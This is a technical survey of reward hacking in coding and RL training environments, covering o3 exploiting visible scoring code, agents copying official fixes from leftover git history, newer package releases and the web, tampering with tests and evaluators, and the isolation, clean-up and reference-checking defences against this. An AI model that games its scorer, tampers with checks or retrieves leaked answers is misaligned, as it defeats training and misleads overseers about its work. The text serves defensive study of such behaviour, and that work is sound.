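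METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which METR suggests made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to think of doing so. But METR warns that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software through which the model worked was different.

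The difference between the two sets therefore can't measure the effect of visible scoring code. The later experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same repaired verifiers with and without visible code. Claude Opus 5 attacked them about five times as successfully when it could read their code. However, those attacks were deliberate, whereas o3 had not been asked to cheat.

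Several systems from 2026 close the loophole that o3 used. The defences from Zhong and colleagues' repair loop use separate processes, and *Multi-step SWE* uses a restricted account. METR had suggested that fixing the scoring code might work better than punishing the model, although it expected this to be harder.

### Leaks through the workspace

In a repair task, a policy that finds the official fix will pass a live comparison as easily as it would pass predetermined tests, however well the developer isolates the scorer.

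One place to find it is the project's history. Developers usually build the workspace by copying a project from GitHub and resetting it to the version before the fix. Git, the version-control system, saves each version as a commit. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, resetting a project doesn't delete its later commits. Even after a developer removes the names that point to them, Git normally keeps the data for a grace period. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes this leak in SWE-Bench Pro, where an uncleaned history can still refer to the fix.

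*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such case in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent searched the full commit history, which had been left in the workspace, and found a commit that made the same change as the official fix. It copied that commit almost line by line, and its patch passed the tests. The agent called the change "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that it had found an older commit. If so, deleting only the commits made after the bug report would not have prevented the leak.

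When a developer builds the project with the fix applied to check that the tests pass, the build may also leave behind compiled files or cached copies that contain the fix. Even a clue that a fix exists can change what an agent does. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The version of jq installed in the workspace was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began to look for the solution.

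Agents can find a solution more directly through package indexes and the open internet. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that an agent asked to fix pytest, a Python testing tool, instead installed a newer release and read the repaired code. Other agents downloaded the latest Matplotlib source or read the discussion of a Django bug to find the change that fixed it.

### How much looking up the answer helps

Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding editor and trains its own models. He had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without showing it which had passed. The auditor found that 63% of successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Across all attempts, 57% found it on the web and 9% searched the project's history for it.

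Cursor then removed the history, restricted network access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but its own model had the largest drop in the study. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before the SWE-bench maintainers cleaned up the project histories, so the results partly reflect a leak that newer copies don't have.

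Opus 4.8 passed with a retrieved fix in about 55% of its attempts (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve one, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself. Retrieval inflated the benchmark score by those 14 points, but it could do more harm in training, because every attempt that passed with a retrieved fix would earn the reward and reinforce looking up the answer.

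Similar leaks affect other kinds of evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, cites tests by Scale AI in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

The Qwen Team removed commits made after the official change and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then measured which shortcuts correlated with passing in its training tasks. The table, from *The Verification Horizon*, gives the share of rollouts that contained each behaviour and the pass rate of those rollouts. The overall pass rate was 59.99%.

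| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving solution artefacts | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing patches with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the scoring setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |

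Retrieving artefacts had the strongest positive association with passing, although it occurred in few rollouts. Fitting the visible tests was the most common behaviour, and rollouts with this behaviour had a pass rate about eight points below the average. The Qwen Team concludes that cleaning the environment had removed most of the advantage from known leaks.

These associations may understate how useful shortcuts are. If the policy uses shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, those rollouts would have a low pass rate even if the shortcuts helped. Searching the history might therefore have earned some extra rewards despite its below-average pass rate.

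### Clean-up before training

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi, besides removing build files, cleaned caches outside the project that might contain the solution. The developers kept the project's dependencies so that an agent could rebuild it offline. They kept the history up to the starting commit and deleted the rest. They also blocked network access to official fixes and other versions of the package, and told the policy not to retrieve existing solutions.

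A separate "hack agent" then looked for remaining leaks, starting from examples found in early training runs. It found many that the developers had neither seen in training nor covered in their clean-up. They closed these, ran the agent again, found more, and repeated the process until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment. That result depends on how well the agent searched. Xiaomi also kept checking rollouts during training and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero before calculating the group's advantages.

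Gui tested whether models still look for an answer when there is none to find. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and each model attempted every task three times. The sandbox had no network access, no later commits and no leftover Git data. Agents could read the code and propose a fix but couldn't edit anything.

Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. In a typical run, the model started with honest work, then searched the project's history when it got stuck, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the file system. Models did this mostly on the harder tasks, and none did it when the task was to correct an email address in a file header or add a label to an image format.

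Gui counted attempts rather than successes, and the count probably includes some innocent behaviour. Listing installed source code falls into the most serious category, but Gui accepts that inspecting installed packages was ordinary engineering on one task about a broken build. Gui didn't test GPT or Qwen models.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no other suspicious searches, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the problem. Cursor's results for the same model contradict this, probably because Cursor's agents could reach the web and Gui's couldn't. A model may readily use an answer it can find with one web search, but not search for one on a machine without web access. Jain also notes that hacking became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

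Gui believes the models picked up the habit of searching from training environments that leaked answers. The study didn't train any models, so it can't confirm this, but *SWE-Master* (2026) offers some support. Throughout training, its environments blocked attempts to fetch the official fix and returned a warning. When the developers later lifted the restriction on Git commands, the model's score fell slightly. They attribute this to the model never having learned to exploit those commands. But MiMo-V2.6-Flash also searched in Gui's sandbox, even though Xiaomi had cleaned its training environments. The habit may have come from an earlier stage of training or from leaks that Xiaomi missed.

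### Isolation, layer by layer

Running the candidate in a separate process would have stopped o3's program, but the candidate may still be able to open the scorer's files if both processes use the same account. A restricted account prevents this, and a separate container or machine leaves fewer permissions to misconfigure. Each extra layer of isolation adds to the running time.

The full comparison protocol runs the reference first, where the candidate can't access it. For stronger protection, a harness can instead run the reference after the candidate has finished, so that the answers don't exist while the candidate is running. It would then discard any inputs on which the reference fails. Neither order helps if the candidate's container includes another copy of the reference, for example inside an installed package.

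The protocol passes plain data in one direction, so a candidate cannot tamper with the equality check or learn which inputs it failed. But the policy still receives its reward, and many rewards on the same task can gradually teach it what passes on a fixed list of inputs. They reveal much less about fresh inputs.

Drawing the seed after submission helps only if the policy can't predict it, which rules out deriving it from the task number or the date. Even with an unpredictable seed, the policy may still know what kind of inputs to expect, which was enough to exploit KernelBench's ReLU task. A policy that needs to test its work can have a practice generator, as long as the harness uses a different seed for scoring.

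A developer can delete only the later commits from the project's history, as Xiaomi does, or replace the whole history with a single commit, as Jain and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describe. Keeping older commits gives the policy information that engineers ordinarily use, but the bluemonday case suggests that an older commit can contain the answer. Cursor restores the original history when it scores the result, so that the tests run as usual. Removing history does not remove copies in caches or build files.

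Blocking network access keeps the policy off the web, but some tasks need to install packages. Cursor's harness sends requests through a proxy that allows only approved package registries, which Jain calls a best-effort control. A registry may still offer a newer release that contains the fix, like the one Xiaomi's agent installed for pytest. A private mirror could avoid this by offering only versions from before the fix. Access to the repository history and the network must both be restricted, because the policy can find the fix through either one.

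### A reference the policy remembers

These measures don't remove what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Many references come from public code, which the model may have read in pretraining. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their code. When the download failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had.

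In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repairs in nine programming languages, after removing later commits from the workspaces. Three language models judged whether each attempt used a shortcut, such as writing code from a remembered official fix. The table shows the share of attempts that both passed the tests and benefited from a shortcut.

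| Model | Network open | Network closed | Network closed, with an originality instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7% | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 18.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 26.3% | 6.6% |

Blocking network access reduced successful shortcuts by more than half but hardly changed how often the models tried one. With the web and later commits unavailable, the models' memory probably accounts for much of the middle column.

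The instruction in the last column told the models to work only from the supplied code and not to use upstream sources, later commits, local caches or memorised solutions. It cut the share of attempts with any sign of a shortcut from 59–91% to 9–14%. Pass rates barely changed. GLM scored 75.1% without the instruction and 75.0% with it, and the other two models gained about two points. The models may not have needed memorised solutions, or they may have kept using them without mentioning it, since the judges could see only the recorded reasoning and actions. In a sample of one model's attempts, human reviewers agreed with the judges on 82.3% of verdicts about whether a shortcut had succeeded.

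An instruction of this kind is easy to add, but it doesn't always work. When METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve a task as intended, o3 still planned to hack in most of the 20 attempts with each prompt. That test used an older model on a single task, and the hack targeted the scorer instead of a published fix. Ludwig and colleagues didn't train their models with the instruction, so their results don't show whether it would still work when training rewards ignoring it.

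Ludwig and colleagues count remembering the answer as a shortcut if the model acts on it, but Gui counts it as honest because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. Gui's rule is the only practical one for a reward based on correctness, since a remembered program that matches the reference is correct. But rewarding recall may teach the policy to rely on it, which won't help with code the policy has never seen.

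Tasks without a published answer avoid most of the problem. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks, Ludwig and colleagues closed the network and then found no shortcuts that led to a pass for two of the three models, and a rate of 7.7% for the third. Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code for the same reason, and the network can stay open for those. A developer who has only public code could change the required behaviour, for example by giving a date parser an unusual rule for two-digit years. The reference and the task statement would both need the new rule, and the output of a program copied from memory would then differ from the reference's on any input the rule affects.

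## Where references come from and how far they can be trusted

Hiding a reference doesn't help if its outputs are wrong. Developers usually use an existing program as the reference rather than write one for the training task, and the mistakes to expect depend on where that program came from.

### Six kinds of reference

| Source | Tasks that have one | Likely faults |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted human solution | Contest puzzles | Bugs that the contest's own tests missed |
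| Merged fix | Repairs of public codebases | Arbitrary wording and names, changes that the task statement omits |
| Mature library | Common operations, such as reading a file format | Private conventions in unusual cases |
| Original program | Ports and translations | Outdated defaults, accidental quirks, memory errors |
| Slow, simple version | Optimisation | Rounding differences, no answer in reasonable time on large inputs |
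| Model-written program | Almost any task | Mistakes that the policy is likely to share |

Contest sites collect many accepted solutions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used human solutions from a collection of 1,651 contest problems to produce the expected outputs for their tests. However, acceptance only means that a solution passed the site's tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, stronger tests exposed bugs in solutions labelled correct.

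A maintainer has usually reviewed a merged fix, but the fix is one engineer's choice among many possible repairs. The pandas fix contains a sentence that nobody could derive from the issue, and the sympy fix repairs two bugs that the task statement never mentions.

Mature libraries can disagree with each other. WFDB is a file format for heart recordings and other physiological signals, which researchers read with the original C package or with wfdb-python, a widely used Python library. Sameni (2026) reports in *WFDB-x* that existing implementations differ in how they compute the format's checksum, a number used to detect changes in the data. If a training task were to write a checksum function, the answer counted as correct could depend on which library the developer had picked as the reference.

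The WFDB C package is also an example of an original program serving as the reference for a port. Its earliest functions date from 1983. Sameni directed an AI assistant in rewriting it in seven languages, with the C source code as the standard. The project runs 1,098 test cases on each new version and compares its printed output, error messages and files with those of the C programs, nearly always byte for byte.

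The same project uses slow code to check fast code. The C library reads recordings one frame at a time. The new versions decode a whole block at once, and the C++, Rust and Julia ones read recordings 1.5 to 6.9 times faster than the C library. Randomised tests compare each fast routine with the frame-by-frame code it replaces. Simple code is often the easiest reference to trust, because a person can read all of it.

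A model can write a reference for almost any task. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies the errors in 86,726 model-written programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. Even the largest models often made simple mistakes, and the code often lacked basic input validation or memory-safety checks. A reference with such a gap may work on ordinary inputs but overflow on the boundary cases that a good generator produces. Because the collection contains only failing programs, it doesn't show how common these errors are overall.

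### When the reference is wrong

Because a candidate has to reproduce the reference's bugs, training can make the policy's programs worse. The WFDB C package uses a separate program to sort annotations, the labels that mark heartbeats and other events in a recording. Under some conditions, it silently discards annotations. If a user writes annotations at times 5, 0 and 3, the finished file contains only the first. A strict comparison would reject a better port that keeps all three, and would teach the policy to lose data.

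Sameni patched a copy of the C programs to remove this and several other faults, and took the expected outputs from the patched copy. The new versions also have a legacy mode, with 877 test cases of its own, that reproduces the original behaviour for researchers who need to repeat old results. Whether a quirk counts as a bug therefore depends on the purpose of the port. A developer has to decide which quirks count as bugs before training and list them in the task statement.

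Some faults in a reference produce output that the policy cannot reliably reproduce. Late in the project, a fuzzer generated random recordings and ran randomly chosen tools on them, using the C programs and the seven versions in the new languages. If only some of the seven differed from C, the mistake was in the new code, but if all seven agreed with one another and differed from C, the mistake was in C. The mistakes in C included integer overflows and reads of uninitialised or freed memory, where the output can depend on whatever the memory happens to contain. If the C programs had been the reference in a training run, all seven versions would have lost the reward on those inputs, and probably nobody would have investigated.

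The agreement of the seven versions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of them and the later ones followed the structure of the Python version. The main evidence against the C code is that the project reproduced and examined every difference.

A reference can also be right but stricter than the specification. Any one JavaScript engine would be too strict a reference if other engines had to print exactly the same text. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that harmless differences between engines can outnumber real bugs by more than 100 to 1. Their system, SmartOracle, uses one language model to isolate a difference, another to look up the relevant part of the JavaScript standard, and a third to look for flaws in the reasoning. It recognised 37 of 44 known bugs in one collection, but also reported 24 of 136 harmless differences as bugs.

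If there were 100 harmless differences for every real bug, that error rate would produce about 18 false alarms per bug. Many correct programs would therefore get no reward if SmartOracle were the comparator. It would be more useful before training, when a developer can use it to find places where the standard allows more than one behaviour and confirm them by hand.

### The arithmetic of false fails

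Suppose a correct program disagrees with the reference on a fraction ε of the inputs the generator can draw. The harness will reject it within n draws with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is about 9.5% for ε = 0.1% and 100 draws. The same formula gives the chance of catching a wrong program, because the comparison shows only that the two programs differ, not which one is wrong. More draws therefore catch more wrong programs but also reject more correct ones.

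| Inputs on which the reference and a correct program disagree | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 3,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

A reference has to be far more accurate than the programs it screens. Catching most programs that are wrong on one input in a thousand takes 3,000 randomly drawn inputs. With that many, a reference that is wrong on one input in ten thousand causes a quarter of correct attempts to be rejected.

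Allowing an occasional mismatch is a poor solution. If the harness accepts one disagreement in 100 draws, the false-fail rate at ε = 0.1% drops from 9.5% to about 0.5%. But the gcd program that mishandled 15, 63, 255 and 511 would then pass 94% of the time instead of 67%.

The effect of a false fail on training depends on the rest of the group. If all eight rollouts are correct and face the same inputs, they pass or fail together, so every advantage is zero and a false fail only wastes a visit to the task. If one of the eight repeats the reference's mistake, all eight still pass on 90.5% of visits, and every advantage is again zero. On the other 9.5%, only the faulty program passes. It gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct program gets −0.38, so each of these updates pushes the policy towards the mistake.

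This matters only if the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. An odd bug in decades-old C code is unlikely to appear in a rollout by chance, but a mistake that many programmers or models make is much more likely to.

### Agreement among several programs

A developer without a trusted program could collect several untrusted ones and treat their common answer as correct. By the 1980s, engineers had proposed a similar method for testing safety-critical software. They argued that two independently written programs were unlikely to contain the same faults, so agreement between them could replace checking the outputs by hand. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this argument in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

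In Knight and Leveson's study, 27 students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write Pascal programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program from an earlier study. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

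Some overlap between failures is to be expected by chance. If program i fails on a random input with probability p_i, and failures are independent, then the probability that two or more of N programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one fails. For the students' programs, the formula predicts about 126 shared failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255 in the experiment, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

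Each common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. Four programs, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with unlimited precision but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

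In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. They replaced the students with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, drawn from five agents, 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Their reference was a new Python program that they had checked with 82 unit tests.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
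|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 entry tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs were more often flawless, but the faulty ones were very similar. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agents.

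The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points formed a long, flat triangle, that circle was much larger than the smallest one that covers them, so the programs wrongly reported that the points didn't fit.

The mistake seems to account for a set of 419 inputs that recurs throughout the results. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 random tests 92% of the time, so the entry tests were unlikely to remove it.

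Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they conclude that voting is worthwhile despite the shared faults. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures by individual programs. Dropping it would have lowered the average to 173 without any voting.

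The share of groups that were completely right matters more for a training environment. 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The rest were wrong on 416 inputs on average and 419 at most. A developer who used the majority vote of three programs as the reference would still have had nearly a one-in-three chance of getting a faulty one, usually because two of the three had made the same geometric mistake.

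A majority vote can also reject a correct answer when the specification allows several. In the JavaScript example, a vote would have rejected the one engine that included the function's name, even though the standard permits including it.

### References written by a relative of the policy

If the model that writes the reference resembles the policy, both may make the same mistake. A program with that mistake then matches the reference on every input and earns the reward, so drawing more test inputs cannot expose it. A correct program loses the reward whenever the test inputs include one where the mistake changes the output. Because the policy already makes the mistake often, many groups of sampled programs will contain it, and training will reinforce it.

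Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured how much a shared origin affects whether solutions fail together. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages, and the study kept the solutions that passed three basic tests. On average, 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did so on edge cases. Failures overlapped more between solutions from the same model than between solutions from different models, and this gap roughly doubled on edge cases.

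The study then measured how much majority voting among three solutions improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. The share was 44% for groups that drew on at least two models and 27% for groups from a single model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a developer can't get an independent reference from the policy's own model by changing the prompt.

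Many of the models in that study were small or fairly old. The replication of the missile experiment included stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents, so a different agent often made the same mistake. But none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that entered the study failed, and any one of them would have exposed the geometry mistake in the others.

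A developer who has to use a model-written reference should therefore get it from a different developer's model, and preferably one that uses a different method from the policy's likely choice. For the gcd task, a reference that tries every possible b doesn't depend on the mistaken assumption that the best b has the opposite digits. It would be too slow for large numbers, but the assumption already fails at 15. A different algorithm doesn't help if both models have misread the task statement.

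### Reducing the damage from a faulty reference

The obvious precaution is to test the reference before training. The gold program had run several million test cases in the earlier study, and a team had reviewed its code after translating it into Pascal. A developer can run a reference twice on each input, ideally on different machines, and discard inputs that give different outputs. That would catch many reads of uninitialised memory. If there are several accepted solutions, the developer can compare their outputs and investigate each difference, although this misses mistakes that all of them share.

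If most rollouts in a training group agree with one another on an input but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong, as the C programs sometimes were. The harness can record such inputs for review, but it shouldn't change the expected answer automatically, because the rollouts come from one model and may share a mistake. Sameni similarly let the AI assistant report a suspected error in an expected result, with evidence, but not change the result to make a program pass.

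Restricting the inputs removes disagreements about behaviour that the task statement leaves open. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had one language model write input generators and another check that the inputs satisfied the stated constraints. They did not reuse inputs from a fuzzer because these could break the problems' rules. The restriction shouldn't go further than the statement requires, since the policy can exploit whatever the generator leaves out, as happened with the ReLU kernel.

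For some inputs, the comparator can accept more than one output. The missile specification doesn't say whether a program should measure the angle between three points from the inside or the outside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rule for comparing decimal numbers allows a small relative error, so they can give different answers near the threshold. The reference in the 2026 study measured the inside angle, so programs that used the outside angle failed on some inputs. A fairer harness would calculate the answer both ways and accept either, or discard inputs too close to the threshold. Loosening the numerical tolerance for every input would be simpler, but it can let wrong programs pass.

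Sometimes the outputs match only after the harness converts them to a common form. FLAC, a compression format that WFDB files can use, allows the same signal to be compressed in different ways, so two correct programs can write different files. WFDB-x therefore decodes both files and compares the signals.

If there are too many acceptable outputs to list, the harness can check properties of the output instead of comparing it with the reference's, so a bug in the reference wouldn't carry over into the check. For a compression program, it can decode the file and check that the result matches the original signal. For a sorting function, it can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For the annotation files, it can check that every label is present and in time order.

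However, the properties have to rule out every wrong answer, and a wrong program can easily satisfy an incomplete set. A sorting function that always returns an empty list passes a check that its output is in order, and an encoder that stores the signal uncompressed passes a check that its output decodes perfectly. Even a complete set of properties can be weaker in practice than comparing outputs with a reference. For example, the two starting values and the addition rule fully determine the Fibonacci function. Suppose a harness checks the starting values and then tests the rule at random values of n. A program that returns 1 for n = 1 and 0 for everything else breaks the rule only at n = 2 and n = 3, so random checks would almost never catch it. Comparing its output with a reference would catch it at nearly any value of n.

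## What the comparison costs

A developer pays for some parts of a reference comparison once per task and for others at every training step.

| Part | When it arises | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the input generator | Once per task | Complicated rules for valid inputs |
| Running the reference | Once per group, or once per rollout if the inputs differ | A slow reference |
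| Running the candidates | Every rollout | Many inputs |
| Isolating the two programs | Every rollout | Separate containers or machines |
| Settling disputes | When outputs differ for an unclear reason | Vague task statements, faulty references |

### A worked example

Suppose a training step has 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each, the harness uses 100 inputs, and every program takes 50 milliseconds per input. Running the 256 candidates then takes 256 × 100 × 0.05 = 1,280 processor-seconds.

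| Scoring method | Candidates | Reference | Total processor-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed tests with stored answers | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Comparison, inputs shared within each group | 1,280 | 80 | 1,360 |
| Comparison, new inputs for each rollout | 1,280 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

With T tasks, G rollouts per task, n shared inputs, and running times of c for a candidate and r for the reference, the total is

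$$T\,n\,(G\,c + r)$$

The reference uses as much processor time as all the candidates together only when r = Gc, here 0.8 seconds per input, 16 times as long as one candidate takes. If the reference is faster, most of the processor time goes to running the candidates on more inputs. A fixed list of 100 tests would need the same 1,280 processor-seconds.

Lu and colleagues also used 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each, and their 160-step runs took 13.5 to 24.5 hours on eight graphics processors, or about five to nine minutes per step. On 64 ordinary processors, the comparison in the example would take 21 seconds, or 4% to 7% of a step. Some of that time can overlap with other work. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the verifier runs while the model is still generating other answers, and a shorter time limit for the verifier doesn't shorten the training step. In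 *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training one of NVIDIA's models, scoring programs asynchronously cut the checking time per batch from 1,172 seconds to 416.

Fifty milliseconds is a little low for contest puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports an average of 88 milliseconds for its original tests, which would raise the total to about 2,400 processor-seconds. The number of inputs matters more. Catching most programs that are wrong on one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random, and the comparison would then need more than ten minutes on the same 64 processors, longer than the rest of the step. Good boundary inputs would take much less processor time.

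Some developers already use more processor time than this to run fixed tests. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), checking 2,048 programs takes 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. That is up to 80 processor-seconds per program, compared with about five in the example.

Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing tool, DIFUZZI, stops by default after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds per candidate, whichever comes first. If the two programs each took 50 milliseconds per input, the time would run out after about 600 inputs. Sixty seconds for each of 256 rollouts comes to 15,360 processor-seconds, about 11 times the processor time in the example. The tool also has to rerun the reference for every candidate, because it uses the coverage of both programs to choose inputs.

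### Why a group should share its inputs

Testing every program on the same inputs removes nearly all of the computation needed to run the reference. It also makes the rewards fairer, because identical programs always receive the same reward. If each program were tested on its own 100 inputs drawn at random, two copies of a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would receive opposite rewards 46% of the time.

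Sharing inputs also helps when the programs differ. With separate inputs, a program can score lower than another even if it is right wherever the other is right. Sharing inputs prevents this. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, applies the same principle to stored tests. It picks 20 of the available tests at random for each group of answers and uses them for every answer in the group.

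The disadvantage is that the harness tries fewer inputs, 1,600 per step in the example instead of 25,600. If the shared inputs miss a mistake, every copy of the faulty program passes. The program's average pass rate stays the same, but on any one visit its copies all pass or all fail.

Sharing also lets the harness run identical programs only once. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a cache that does this within each step.

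### Generators and disputes

A generator takes little compute to run but can take a lot of work to get right. DIFUZZI needs only one generator per reference and reuses it for every candidate. The 100 trial runs that check the generator would take five seconds at 50 milliseconds each. In the main experiments by Lu and colleagues, the 256 tasks averaged 160 rollouts each, so a one-off check of this length would add negligible time.

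Losing tasks can be a bigger drawback. For *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a model wrote ten test generators per problem, and the developers sampled 15 tests from each. They kept only tests on which human solutions agreed, then removed unreliable tests, mislabelled solutions and unsuitable problems. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems. The developers accepted losing some usable problems to get cleaner labels.

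Disputes continue during training. Over 160 steps, the harness in the example would draw 256,000 inputs. If the reference were wrong on one in 10,000, about 26 would expose a fault in it. An engineer could investigate that many, provided the harness can separate them from the far more numerous mistakes by candidates. A task statement that doesn't specify ordinary behaviour could produce thousands of disputes, and the developer would do better to fix the statement or drop the task.

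### The overhead of isolation

Starting a new process for every input is wasteful for short programs, because starting Python alone can take tens of milliseconds. A harness can instead pass all 100 inputs to one process per candidate, but then a program that leaves data behind after one input may go wrong on the next. The sandbox also affects running time. *Klear-CodeTest* reports that its own sandbox takes 44.6% less time than Firejail, a common one, with 100 tests per problem.

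The best measurement of the overhead of protected scoring comes from a related field. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) studied agents that edit machine-learning code to improve a model's test score and could also edit the script that calculated the score. The study locked the evaluator by calculating the score with a clean copy of the script, outside the agent's workspace.

Agents that had not been told to cheat tampered with the evaluation in half of the episodes when the evaluator was unlocked. Locking it prevented any successful tampering but raised the median running time by about 25% to 31%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the increase to additional checks and more evaluation runs. Full protection added only about 2% when a control agent made no edits. Even with the evaluator locked, scripted attacks read the test data in every episode until the researchers also blocked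 access to those files.

The two language models in the study were small and old, and the episodes included training a model, so the percentages don't apply directly to short functions. The even split may also reflect the study's design, because each language model ran in two agent set-ups with equal numbers of episodes, and perhaps the models always edited the script in one set-up and never in the other.

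Isolation can also change the result of a correct program. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs training sandboxes, reports that 15 of the 500 official fixes in SWE-bench Verified received different verdicts under different execution conditions. For eleven of them, the verdict changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. A developer therefore has to rerun the reference after tightening the sandbox's restrictions.

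### Slow references, kernels and whole applications

The simplest reference implementation for a puzzle often tries every possibility. If it tries every subset of a list, each additional item doubles its running time, so a reference that takes 50 milliseconds for 15 items would take about 51 seconds for 25. Running it on 100 inputs for each of 16 tasks would take about 82,000 processor-seconds per training step, even with shared inputs, and would account for nearly all of the comparison's computing time.

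If the reference tries every subset, the developer can restrict the random inputs to short lists, but then a candidate that does the same will pass even if it is too slow to be useful on long lists. A few long lists with answers calculated in advance can catch it. These are fixed tests, so the developer has to hide them and replace them from time to time.

Graphics-processor kernels are a different problem because the reward usually includes speed, and other work on the same processor distorts the timing. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reserves 128 graphics processors for checking and timing kernels, and gives each job exclusive use of its hardware. *Kevin* (2025) uses the same eight processors to generate and test kernels. Each processor moves the language model out of its memory before testing, and generation stops until the model is loaded again.

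*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes running both the reference and the candidate for every request and averaging the running time over 100 executions. A harness can reduce this work by timing only kernels that have passed the comparison. It could also store the reference's running time, but stored timings become inaccurate when the condition of the machines changes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, which times ordinary programs, stored and fresh measurements had a rank correlation of only 0.54 until the developers corrected for this drift, which raised it to 0.96. Timing programs on the busy training machines was even less reliable, and unchanged code moved by an average of 41 percentage points in a ranking against human solutions.

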